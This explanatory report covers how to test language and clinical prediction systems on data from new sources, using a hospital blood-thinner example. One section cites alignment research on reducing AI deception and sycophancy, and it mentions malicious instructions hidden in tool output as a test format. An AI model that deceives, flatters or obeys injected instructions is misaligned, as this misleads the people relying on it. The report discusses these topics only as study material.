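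Accuracy at a new hospital can differ substantially from the average, even when the average is known precisely. With ten hospitals and 200 records from each, the average is known to within 3.5 points, but accuracy at an eleventh hospital could plausibly be 10 points above or below it. A hospital about to install the system should care more about that range than about the average.

Medical researchers have long known about this problem, and Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) titled a paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But medical studies often haven't taken the problem into account. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a review of 78 external validation studies from 2010, of which 46% had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. It adds that most such studies can at best assess a model in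 one specific setting, so several are needed to judge how well it generalizes.

When several hospitals supply data, researchers can develop a system on all but one, test it on the remaining hospital, and repeat this for each hospital. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* did this for a conventional risk model with 1,782 patients from four hospitals. The AUROC was 0.769 on the patients used to fit the model and 0.753 on the pooled predictions for the left-out hospitals. At one of these hospitals it was 0.777, higher than either figure. Pooling hides such differences, so a report should also include the results for each hospital. Even then, results from four hospitals in one city are weak evidence of how a model would perform at a hospital in another country.

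## Why artificial and extreme shifts can mislead

Artificially shifted test sets and public datasets on which models already fail can overstate or understate how much performance would drop in deployment. They are attractive substitutes for an external source because collecting labeled records from, say, ten hospitals is expensive. A program that misspells words, or a language model that rewrites notes in another style, can turn one labeled test set into dozens of shifted ones in an afternoon, and the public datasets are free.

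### Robustness to corruptions need not carry over

The best evidence on whether synthetic shifts can stand in for natural ones comes from image models and is several years old. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al.) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, as well as adversarial changes, tiny alterations computed to fool a model. The seven natural shifts used unmodified images. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

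Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness (how far its score exceeds what its in-domain score predicts) on artificial and natural shifts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. Several models did very well on corrupted images but no better than expected on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

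Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and blur, correlated more strongly with robustness on new datasets than the average across corruptions did. However, models trained on brightened or blurred images gained little on those datasets, so the correlation did not show how to make models more robust. Adversarial training did improve robustness to one kind of natural shift, the small differences between neighboring video frames, which resemble the changes those models had trained on. But ordinary models still had higher accuracy on one of the two video datasets.

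A better choice of corruptions might better predict how much accuracy models lose on natural shifts. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training a model on one of 40 corruptions protects it against another. They grouped corruptions when training on one protected against the other, which gave six groups, including blurs, lighting changes and color distortions. Then they drew thousands of random test suites from the groups and compared 21 models' accuracy drops on each suite with their drops on five natural shifts.

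Suites of corruptions correlated better with the natural shifts when they drew on more groups. Suites of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions came from two groups, and 0.72 if they came from all six groups. With three corruptions from every group, the correlation rose to 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C, a widely used corruption benchmark. Suites that drew too heavily on one group had lower correlations.

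These figures look far better than 0.24, but part of the difference comes from the measure used. Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, nearly the same pair of tests for which Taori and colleagues found 0.24. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, while Taori and colleagues first removed whatever in-domain accuracy could explain. Laugros and colleagues say that their models had comparable in-domain accuracy, but they range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so differences in general quality may account for some of the correlation. The two studies also used different models.

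None of these numbers should be applied to clinical notes, but the same check still applies. An evaluator who wants to use a typo test as a substitute for testing on notes from a new hospital needs to show, for several systems, that those that do well on one also do well on the other.

### Test sets chosen because models fail on them

Natural text can also mislead if evaluators choose it for its difficulty. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose it this way deliberately when they built BOSS, a benchmark suite for OOD robustness in language tasks. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* argues that earlier researchers had picked popular datasets and that the resulting shifts were too easy. Two of the usual sentiment datasets, SST and IMDb, both consist of movie reviews, so moving from one to the other involves little shift. A model trained on Amazon product reviews even scored higher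 on IMDb than on Amazon.

Their procedure starts with a large and varied in-domain dataset. The OOD datasets have to come from different kinds of source, with at most one from each kind, and have a low similarity in meaning to the in-domain data. (They measure similarity with SimCSE, a model that converts texts into vectors.) Then they train a model on the in-domain data, test it on the candidates, and give priority to the dataset on which it loses most. For sentiment analysis, with Amazon as the in-domain dataset and a score there of 90.9%, the candidates looked like this:

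| Dataset | Text | Average length in words | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| IMDb | Movie reviews | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| Yelp | Yelp reviews | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| SST | Sentences from movie reviews | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be hard | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |

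The average drop is 15.9 points over all six candidate datasets and 33.5 points over the chosen three. Yuan and colleagues had a sound reason to leave out DSC and Yelp, which they class as product reviews like Amazon's. But the two movie-review candidates, SST and IMDb, were about equally similar to Amazon, and performance falls 16 points on SST while it rises 2 on IMDb. IMDb is also an easier task than SST because it contains no neutral reviews.

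All three chosen datasets consist of very short texts, so the rule may have selected for texts that give little evidence of the writer's opinion as much as for unfamiliar domains. Similarity to Amazon does not explain the scores, since DynaSent is more similar to it than IMDb or Yelp is but has the lowest score.

The rule is flawed because it uses only the source drop, which is the sum of the target drop and the in-domain difference. Choosing the dataset with the largest source drop therefore favors datasets that are hard for every model, including one trained on them. Calderon and colleagues found that such challenge sets overstate the problem of distribution shift.

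To support difficult benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues cite *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). Bowman and Dahl do want tests that are hard or large enough to tell good models apart, but they call examples on which current models fail "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Selecting only examples that a current model gets wrong can remove those that test skills the task requires and the model already handles. It also rewards a new model for being different rather than better, because the test leaves out examples that the old model got right and the new one might get wrong.

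They criticize the selection of single examples, which is more drastic than choosing whole datasets. BOSS involves both. Four of its 15 OOD datasets include examples that people or programs made to defeat a model, and GPT-3 generated another two of the datasets. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless lists BOSS under natural shifts and notes that researchers still use it frequently.

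Selecting questions that models fail can inflate a drop in scores even when every change in the test is natural. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the Wikipedia passages in reading tests with versions that Wikipedia editors had revised. They kept the questions and answers, and removed passages that no longer contained the answers. DeBERTa-large, a small model fine-tuned for the task, lost 0.5% of its F1 score on the full set of revised passages from one benchmark. They then searched for questions that models of this type failed after the revision, and collected 234 of them in a challenge set. DeBERTa-large lost 15% on that set.

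GPT-4o wasn't used to select the challenge set, but its performance still fell 8% on it, so some of these revisions are hard for other kinds of model too. But neither the 15% nor the 8% figure is an estimate of how often a model will go wrong on an ordinary revised article.

Such tests can also go out of date quickly. Taori and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a commonsense test built by filtering out whatever was easy for existing models. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Results were similar on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 had got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, but among the most accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The size of a model's gap thus depended heavily on whether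 it was stronger than the model used for filtering.

### When scores reach the floor

If a shift is extreme enough, every system scores no better than guessing, and the test can no longer rank them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) produced this effect step by step in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their main examples came from MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

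The researchers filtered the test examples with an algorithm called AFLite. It represents each example with internal features from one chosen model, called the adversary, and trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the data. It then removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats. They did this with each of 18 adversaries and tested 18 fine-tuned models on the remaining examples.

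Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, all the models scored between 35% and 45%. A few answers could now change a model's rank, and the order depended on which adversary was used. A model based on the same pretrained model as the adversary did especially badly. On two multiple-choice tasks that were harder for the models to begin with, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

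The source drop is particularly misleading at the floor. In the BOSS results, a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 89.4% there and 36.2% on ANLI, a three-way test that people wrote to fool models. When Yuan and colleagues added altered copies of the training sentences, a method meant to improve robustness, the scores were 65.6% and 34.5%. The method had badly damaged the model, yet its source drop shrank from 53 points to 31. When the external score is close to chance, the drop is approximately

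$$\text{source drop} \approx SS - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $SS$ is the in-domain score and $k$ is the number of equally common answers. The best model then has the largest drop, whatever its robustness.

ANLI was too hard for comparing the small models, but it was not impossible. A larger T5 reached 46% after fine-tuning on MNLI, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reached 51% with examples in its prompt, though both are old models now. Similarly, if a British hospital tested two English-language systems on Finnish notes and both scored at chance, the result would not help it choose one for English notes from another city. An evaluator should therefore report the chance score next to the result and check that at least one system scores clearly above it.

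### When the change damages the label

A synthetic test usually keeps the original label and assumes that the change has not affected the right answer. This is risky in specialist text. One wrong letter and one missing letter turn "hypertension" into "hypotension". Deleting "no" from "no sign of infection" reverses the finding, and a paraphrase that replaces "shall" with "may" turns a contractual duty into an option. The test then counts a correct reading of the altered text as an error.

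The error can be large enough to look like a real drop. Take a yes-or-no task, and suppose that a system gets a share $a$ of the answers right both before and after the change, but that the change has reversed the true answer in a share $d$ of the records. If the two are independent, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-d) + (1-a)d$$

so the apparent drop is $d(2a-1)$. With an accuracy of 90% and damage to 10% of the records, the system appears to lose 8 points although its reading is as good as before.

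Selecting examples that models fail on makes this problem worse, because some of those apparent failures are examples with doubtful labels. Phang and colleagues found that their filter kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these examples may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled, but a single official answer is a poor standard for those too.

Natural changes can also invalidate labels. In the Wikipedia study, people checked 210 revised passages that had caused at least one model to fail. They found that a reader could still get the right answer in 86% of them, but the other 14% were not fair tests. This check covered only one of the nine datasets. Language models had their largest average loss, 22%, on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. If an editor corrects a number in a DROP passage, the right answer may change even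 though the old answer still appears in the text. Some of the 22% loss may therefore come from invalid labels.

The remedy is to have someone who has not seen the original label answer a sample of the altered records.

### When artificial shifts understate the problem

The errors described so far mostly exaggerate the danger. Artificial shifts can also understate it, because they change only what their designer thought of, and a new source may differ in other ways. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared both kinds of shift on the same system.

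The experiments tested a probe rather than a language model's answers. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a medical statement is correct. A hospital might use such a probe to flag errors before they reach a doctor.

The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in the styles of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual internet English, which produced 4,000 texts. The researchers gave each text to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained the probe on the models' activations for 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles.

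They also trained probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others. Then they tested the MedQA probe on two other exam collections, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA (from Indian entrance exams). The average AUROC on textbook-style MedQA was 0.775.

| Change | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Machine-written versions in other styles | 0.10 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
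| Questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA the probe scored between 0.52 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Testing only on the rewritten questions would have led one to expect about half of this loss, even though the rewriting changed the text substantially. By one measure, the clinical-note and casual versions were six to seven times as unpredictable to a language model as the original questions.

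Mishra and colleagues tried to find out what was different about MedMCQA. When they recast 100 of its questions in MedQA's format, the AUROC hardly changed (0.559, compared with 0.561). Even the largest style effect and the specialty effect together came to only 0.15, short of 0.21. By elimination, they suspect the difference lies in how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, which none of the rewriting had changed, but they did not test this directly.

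The contrast with MMLU-medical is weaker than it appears in the table. For each style, the researchers used the layer of the model where the probe worked best, but for the other exams they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average loss from rewriting ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, and the upper end exceeds the loss on MMLU-medical. Only the MedMCQA result clearly shows a natural shift causing a larger loss than rewriting.

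The machine-written patient style was a fair substitute for real questions when testing the probe with the two larger models. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the probe scored 0.70 and 0.68 with these models, close to its results on the imitation. With the two smaller models, it fell to 0.61 and 0.54. The forum questions differed from MedQA in more than style, so this drop does not show that the imitation was poor.

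### What synthetic tests do better

The strongest argument for synthetic tests is that they can isolate a cause. Notes from two hospitals differ in vocabulary, grammar, patients and much else, and comparing them can't fully separate the effects of these differences. An evaluator who edits the text can change one feature and leave the others alone. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) did this with questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark for language models. Replacing words while preserving the meaning lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for changing the sentence structure. The models' ranking stayed much the same on MMLU but changed more on harder tasks.

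Synthetic records can also help with groups too small to test reliably. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) proposes 3S Testing, a method for data in tables, such as patients' ages and test results. It trains a generative model on the real test records, generates many more records for the small group, and scores the system on those. The generator has no new information, but it can learn patterns from the whole dataset, such as blood pressure rising with age, that also hold in a group of only eight patients. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error in the estimated performance was 11.9 with synthetic records and 20.3 with only the real ones.

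The same method can simulate data from a new country. Van Breugel and colleagues used US cancer records and only summary information about some features of the British patients to estimate how well seven classifiers would do in Britain. The estimates had an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.258 for the unadjusted US results.

That result is impressive, but it depends on relationships in the US records also holding for British patients. The generator learns from those records how all the other variables, including the outcome, relate to the known ones. If British patients with the same characteristics had different outcomes (a conditional shift), the simulation would not reproduce the difference. Clinical notes are also harder to simulate than tabular data, because they have no column for writing style that an evaluator can adjust.

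Low cost is another advantage. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, which uses a language model to plan tests of medical image classifiers. The user describes where the classifier will be used. Two copies of the language model debate which of 22 kinds of image change are realistic there, and the program applies the chosen changes to a sample of images. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs about 50 cents.

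ModelAuditor chose changes in lighting and zoom, among others, to test a skin-cancer classifier intended for smartphone photographs from rural clinics. With modest changes in brightness, the classifier's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, fell from 0.59 to 0.47. (ModelAuditor reported this as missing every third melanoma, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half.) Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on photographs from other hospitals, where the lesions were often off-center and the lighting varied. Its AUROC fell by over 15%. This confirmed that the classifier was fragile, but the new photographs differed in too many ways to confirm each predicted cause.

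The program also suggested altered images for retraining. Across tests on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, retraining recovered only 15–25% of the performance that classifiers had lost at new sources. A generic set of image changes produced worse results on Australian skin photographs than no changes, which suggests that the changes should match the deployment. Kuhn and Buettner say that simulated shifts can never be exhaustive and recommend continued monitoring after deployment.

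Artificial changes can be useful in training even when they are a poor measure of robustness. Wu and colleagues retrained six small models on passages with natural Wikipedia revisions, and separately on passages altered by 13 synthetic methods that changed characters or words. Both kinds of training could make the models more robust to natural revisions, and a synthetic method sometimes helped more. The weakest model gained the most. Training on natural revisions cut its loss on the challenge set from 32% to 18%, although its score on the unrevised passages fell by 7 points.

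This seems to conflict with the image results, where training against corruptions rarely helped on new photographs. One possible explanation is that Wikipedia revisions, like synthetic word changes, are mostly small local edits. Another hospital's notes may differ in what doctors record and in what order, so training on misspelled words would be less likely to help there.

### Matching the test to the question

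An evaluator can choose among these tests by asking what decision the result will inform.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How well will the system work at a new hospital? | Records from that hospital or a similar one, sampled as they arrive and not by difficulty |
| Do abbreviations cause its errors? | The same notes with and without abbreviations, with the labels checked |
| Can someone trick it on purpose? | Adversarial changes |
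| What should its developers fix next? | Examples on which the current version fails, collected again for each new version |
| What might happen if the patients were older? | Simulated records, with the assumptions stated |

The worst case matters most for the question about deliberate tricks, because an attacker will look for it. Taori and colleagues make this point to defend adversarial tests, which they did not want their results to discourage. For the other questions in the table, a worst-case score can still reveal a fault, but it does not show how often the fault will occur.

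Natural records don't suit every purpose either. Bowman and Dahl point out that some tasks have no natural supply of test material. Few people write down a passage, a question about it and the correct answer in their ordinary work. When users type questions into a product, they ask what they think it can handle, so their questions are poor evidence of what they would ask a better one. A hospital can more easily test models on tasks its staff already perform, such as coding diagnoses or sorting referrals, because the records and often the answers already exist.

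## How to choose an external source

It is better to start from the deployment and choose data to suit it. Many evaluators instead start from a labeled dataset that happens to be available, test the system on it, and argue afterwards that the result is relevant to deployment.

Northfield, a large teaching hospital, has built a system that reads discharge summaries, the letters hospitals send to family doctors when patients go home. For each summary, the system reports whether the patient is going home on a blood thinner. The system is a commercial language model with a prompt that Northfield's staff tuned on 400 of their own summaries from 2025. The regional pharmacy service wants to use it at all twelve hospitals in the region, so that a pharmacist can phone patients on blood thinners within a week and check their dose.

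### State the intended use

The evaluator begins by writing down where the system will run, whose records it will read and what kind of documents they are. Starting in April 2027, the system in the example will read the final discharge summary of every adult who leaves a medical or surgical ward at any of the twelve hospitals. A pharmacist will check each patient it flags, but nobody will check the others.

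That last detail makes sensitivity the main metric, because a patient the system misses gets no call, while a false alarm takes a pharmacist a few minutes. The statement also rules out some sources, such as children's hospitals, because the system will never read their records, however good those records are.

Medical statisticians call this approach targeted validation. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) defines it as estimating how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. One of its examples is T-MACS, a model that estimates whether emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city, which is the right test for use in Manchester. A London hospital would need a new test of the same model. Other researchers tested T-MACS in Australia and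 New Zealand. Their results are weak evidence for British hospitals but would be very useful to one in Sydney.

Sperrin and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "valid" or "validated" in general, only valid for the populations and settings in which someone has tested it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide in the *BMJ*, adds that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean a model is approved for use. According to Van Calster and colleagues, a model valid in one setting may not be valid in another because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. For a system that reads text, the measurement procedure includes how staff write and store their notes.

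An external test isn't always necessary. If Northfield planned to use the system only on its own wards, a careful in-domain test with enough records would be sufficient, and results from other hospitals would add little. Sperrin and colleagues point out that some gap in time would still remain, because deployment always comes after the test.

### List the differences that will occur

The next step is to compare the development data with what the system will meet in use.

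| Difference | Northfield's development data | Rest of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | One teaching hospital | One teaching hospital and ten district hospitals |
| Record software | System X | X at four hospitals, Y at five, Z at two |
| Template | Lists every medicine the patient goes home with | At the five Y hospitals, lists only medicines that changed |
| Author | Junior doctors | Also specialist nurses at three hospitals |
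| Population | Mostly urban, median age 61 | Median age 74 at the rural hospitals |
| Period | 2025 | From April 2027 |
| Language | English | Some passages in a second language at two hospitals |
| Jurisdiction | National prescribing rules | The same rules |

An evaluator can fill in most of this table by phoning each hospital's records department and reading ten or twenty summaries from each. Reading the summaries turns up differences that nobody thought to mention. At the five Y hospitals, for example, the template leaves a blood thinner off the list if the patient has taken it for years and the hospital didn't change the prescription. A Y hospital patient with no blood thinner on the list may therefore still be taking one, whereas at Northfield the same list means that the patient isn't.

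The evaluator should prioritize differences by how many records each one affects and whether it could change or hide the right answer. The template matters most on both counts, though for a system that reads contracts, jurisdiction would probably come first. Numerical measures of the distance between two collections of text can supplement the list, but they don't show which differences affect the answer.

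### Find sources that vary in the same ways

The evaluator can now judge each candidate source by how many of the listed differences it contains.

| Candidate source | What differs from the development data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield, autumn 2026 | Period | Use, to separate the effect of time from that of place |
| Southgate, the other teaching hospital | Institution, period | Use |
| Millbrook, a rural hospital | Institution, period, software, template, age of patients | Use |
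| Saltmarsh, a coastal hospital | Institution, period, software, authors, language | Use |
| A public research database from abroad | Nearly everything, including national practice | Leave out: the region will never produce such notes, and the model may have trained on them |
| Northfield summaries rewritten by a language model | Style | Leave out: they cannot show how other hospitals record medicines |

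The foreign database is convenient because it is free and already labeled. Sperrin and colleagues warn against choosing test data for convenience, since such data may not resemble any population in which the model is meant to be used. They cite a review of COVID-19 prediction models in which 35 external validation studies had a high risk of bias because of their participants or data.

Sometimes the right records don't exist or a hospital can't release them. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the population tested and the population intended a validation gap. They recommend describing it openly and, where possible, reweighting the results to fit the intended population. Suppose that the system finds 95% of blood-thinner patients when the summary lists every medicine and 80% when it lists only changes. If 80% of the patients in the test had full lists, its overall sensitivity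 is 0.92. At a hospital with no records to share, where only 30% have full lists, the estimate would be

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.845$$

This assumes that the system does as well on each kind of summary there as it did elsewhere. It also can't help with a kind of summary that the test didn't include.

### Change the data but keep the task

A source can differ so much that it tests a different skill. AI alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, have the same problem when they check whether a fix for one kind of misbehavior works in new situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to raise a model's scores on several benchmarks, while one benchmark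 for each kind of misbehavior stayed hidden from them.

The hidden benchmark had to meet two criteria. It had to probe the same mechanism as the visible ones, and it had to do so on a different distribution. For example, a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because someone told it to are both deceptive, but the mechanisms differ. If a fix for lying under pressure fails on a test of lying to order, the failure doesn't show that the fix generalizes badly. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that leave the mechanism alone:

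| Kind | What changes | Example from the paper | Counterpart at Northfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A separate part of the same benchmark | A privacy test on the EU's data protection law, held out from a benchmark covering several sets of rules | Summaries from a ward that supplied no development data |
| Domain | A different dataset | A new collection of summaries to check for unsupported claims | Summaries from Millbrook |
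| Format | A different form of the task | Malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool that the model is using | The system searches the patient's record itself instead of receiving one summary |

A scenario split is the weakest of these tests, since both parts come from the same benchmark and may share its quirks. Chen and colleagues used some splits because they couldn't find a separate benchmark. For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

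The rule about mechanisms suits a researcher who wants to know whether a particular fix generalizes. A hospital needs to know whether the system works on all the summaries it will have to read. In some of Millbrook's summaries, the system has to infer a blood thinner from a sentence about the patient's history, which is a different skill from reading a list. The pharmacy service must include these summaries in the test, but it should report the results on them separately so that errors of inference aren't mistaken for errors in reading.

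### How many sources are enough

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) found that a single external source can be badly misleading on a standard language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. The accuracies below are for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Guessing gives 50%.

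| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B looks robust on MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing, but no better than guessing on PAWS, which consists of deliberately confusing paraphrases. OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so an evaluator who tested on only one of these datasets would miss that the ranking reverses on the other.

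Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unusually well on one OOD test also does unusually well on another. They saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and tested every saved version. As with effective robustness, they first removed the effect of in-domain performance. For each test set $d$, a fitted curve $f^d$ gives the expected OOD score, and the version saved at step $t$ lies this far above or below it:

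$$e_t^d = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}})$$

The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between these residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(\mathbf{e}^{d_1}, \mathbf{e}^{d_2})$$

These correlations showed no stable pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. If generalization were a single quality that a model has more or less of, the correlations should be mostly positive.

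This is weaker evidence about hospitals than it may seem. Several OPT models scored close to 50% on some test sets, where the residuals are mostly noise, so a lack of pattern is partly expected. Three of the seven sets are adversarial, and the models date from 2022 and 2024. The study also compared versions of a model from one fine-tuning run, which differ less than separate systems do. But the table of accuracies doesn't depend on the correlations, and it is enough to show that one external result can't replace the others.

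*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers a developer who learns from data-rich hospitals and wants to serve a rural population that supplied no data. It shows that, without assumptions about how the hospitals and the rural population are related, collecting data from any number of hospitals cannot absolutely guarantee that the system will work for that population. For example, if all the hospitals are identical and the rural population is very different, the developer learns no more about that population from a hundred hospitals than from one.

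The provable guarantee is relative to the prediction rules, from some initial set, whose error is at most $\beta$ at every hospital. With enough data, a developer can find a rule that does nearly as well in the new population as the worst of these rules. The guarantee is useful when the hospitals are informative, because then even the worst of these rules is good, but otherwise it is almost empty.

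The number of labeled records needed for this, in the worst case and ignoring logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2} \cdot k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of hospitals, $d$ measures the complexity of the set of rules, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $\alpha$ is an error rate that at least one rule achieves at every hospital. The requirement is much easier to meet if a surviving rule is allowed to fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the hospitals, because $1/\gamma$ then replaces $k$. With 200 hospitals and a $\gamma$ of 5%, the factor falls from 200 to 20. However, the guarantee is weaker, since more rules survive and the worst of them may perform worse.

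Dwork and colleagues also prove that a small labeled sample from the new population doesn't reduce the worst-case number of records needed from the hospitals. The sample helps only once it is about large enough to learn from on its own. This result is about training, so it doesn't count against a small local test, which needs far fewer records.

The variety of test sources matters more than their number. A second hospital with the same software, template and kind of patient may add little to the first. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also recommend testing on several diverse external groups before drawing strong conclusions about robustness. Sperrin and colleagues would test at many hospitals before a national rollout and pay attention to how much the results vary.

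The evaluator of the Northfield system can sample every hospital in the region, because there are only twelve. One sensible plan is to label about 400 summaries from each of Southgate, Millbrook and Saltmarsh, which between them cover the listed differences, and 50 from each of the other eight hospitals. If about three patients in ten take a blood thinner, 50 summaries contain about 15 cases, enough to detect only a gross failure. If the evaluator investigates any hospital where the system misses at least four of the 15, they have a 98% chance of catching a problem when the true miss rate is 50%, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm when it is only 8%.

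### Check the labels

Before running the system, the evaluator has to make sure that "yes" and "no" mean the same thing at every source. For example, Boglioni and colleagues removed the examples labeled "neutral", a third label in some of their language task's datasets, because annotation policies differed between datasets.

Two annotators should label a sample from each hospital independently, using the same written guide and without seeing the system's answers. A standard measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

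$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of records on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that the annotators label 100 summaries from each of two hospitals:

| Hospital | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
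|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 27 | 68 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Millbrook | 24 | 60 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Most of the 16 disagreements involved summaries that list only changes. When such a summary didn't mention a blood thinner, one annotator answered "no" and the other guessed from the patient's history. The guide didn't cover this case because it doesn't arise at Northfield. Without the check, the system would have lost points at Millbrook on questions that the annotators couldn't answer consistently either.

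The remedy is to add a third label, "the summary does not say", and relabel the records from both hospitals. If only Millbrook's labels changed, the two scores would be for different tasks, so the difference between them would mean little. The evaluator should then measure agreement again on fresh summaries. The new label is also useful before anyone runs the system. If 12% of Millbrook's summaries don't record whether the patient takes a blood thinner, no system that reads only summaries can determine this for those patients, and the pharmacy service will have to look it up elsewhere.

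Chen and colleagues similarly read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. They confirm that the labels are right and that poor responses show the behavior in question, not a misunderstanding of the test. At Northfield, the same check might reveal that the system fails on Saltmarsh's summaries because the software exports the medicine list as an image. The evaluator should run this check on a few practice records and leave them out of the test.

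### Check for contamination

Test records can reach a system through its development data or the underlying model's pretraining data. The first route is easy to overlook. A patient who moves from Northfield to Millbrook may have summaries at both that share a paragraph of medical history. The evaluator should remove from the test set any patients who appear in the development data, and search for long passages that occur in both sets.

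Pretraining is harder to check when the training data are secret, but some methods can find indirect signs that a model was trained on a test set. One is to give the model the beginning of a record and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Another, Min-K%++, uses the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, since text a model has trained on tends to contain fewer improbable words. Boglioni and colleagues tried both methods. The results were inconclusive in most cases, although they suggested that the models had not memorized the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching such a large collection proved harder than they had expected. A negative result from these methods is therefore weak evidence that a test set is clean.

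Contamination can distort the source drop in either direction. If the model was trained on the external records, its score on them is too high and the drop looks too small. If it was trained on the in-domain test, as may happen with a famous public benchmark, the drop looks too large.

Records that the model can't have seen are the safer choice. Private records are suitable if they have never left the hospital, as are records written after the model's training data ended. For the Northfield system, summaries from autumn 2026 meet both conditions as long as the model's training data end earlier. New records introduce a difference in period, so the evaluator also tests autumn summaries from Northfield itself. If the score falls there too, time may explain part of the drop elsewhere. The hospitals should also make sure that the model's supplier isn't allowed to train on the records they send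 it, or the test set will be of no use for the next version.

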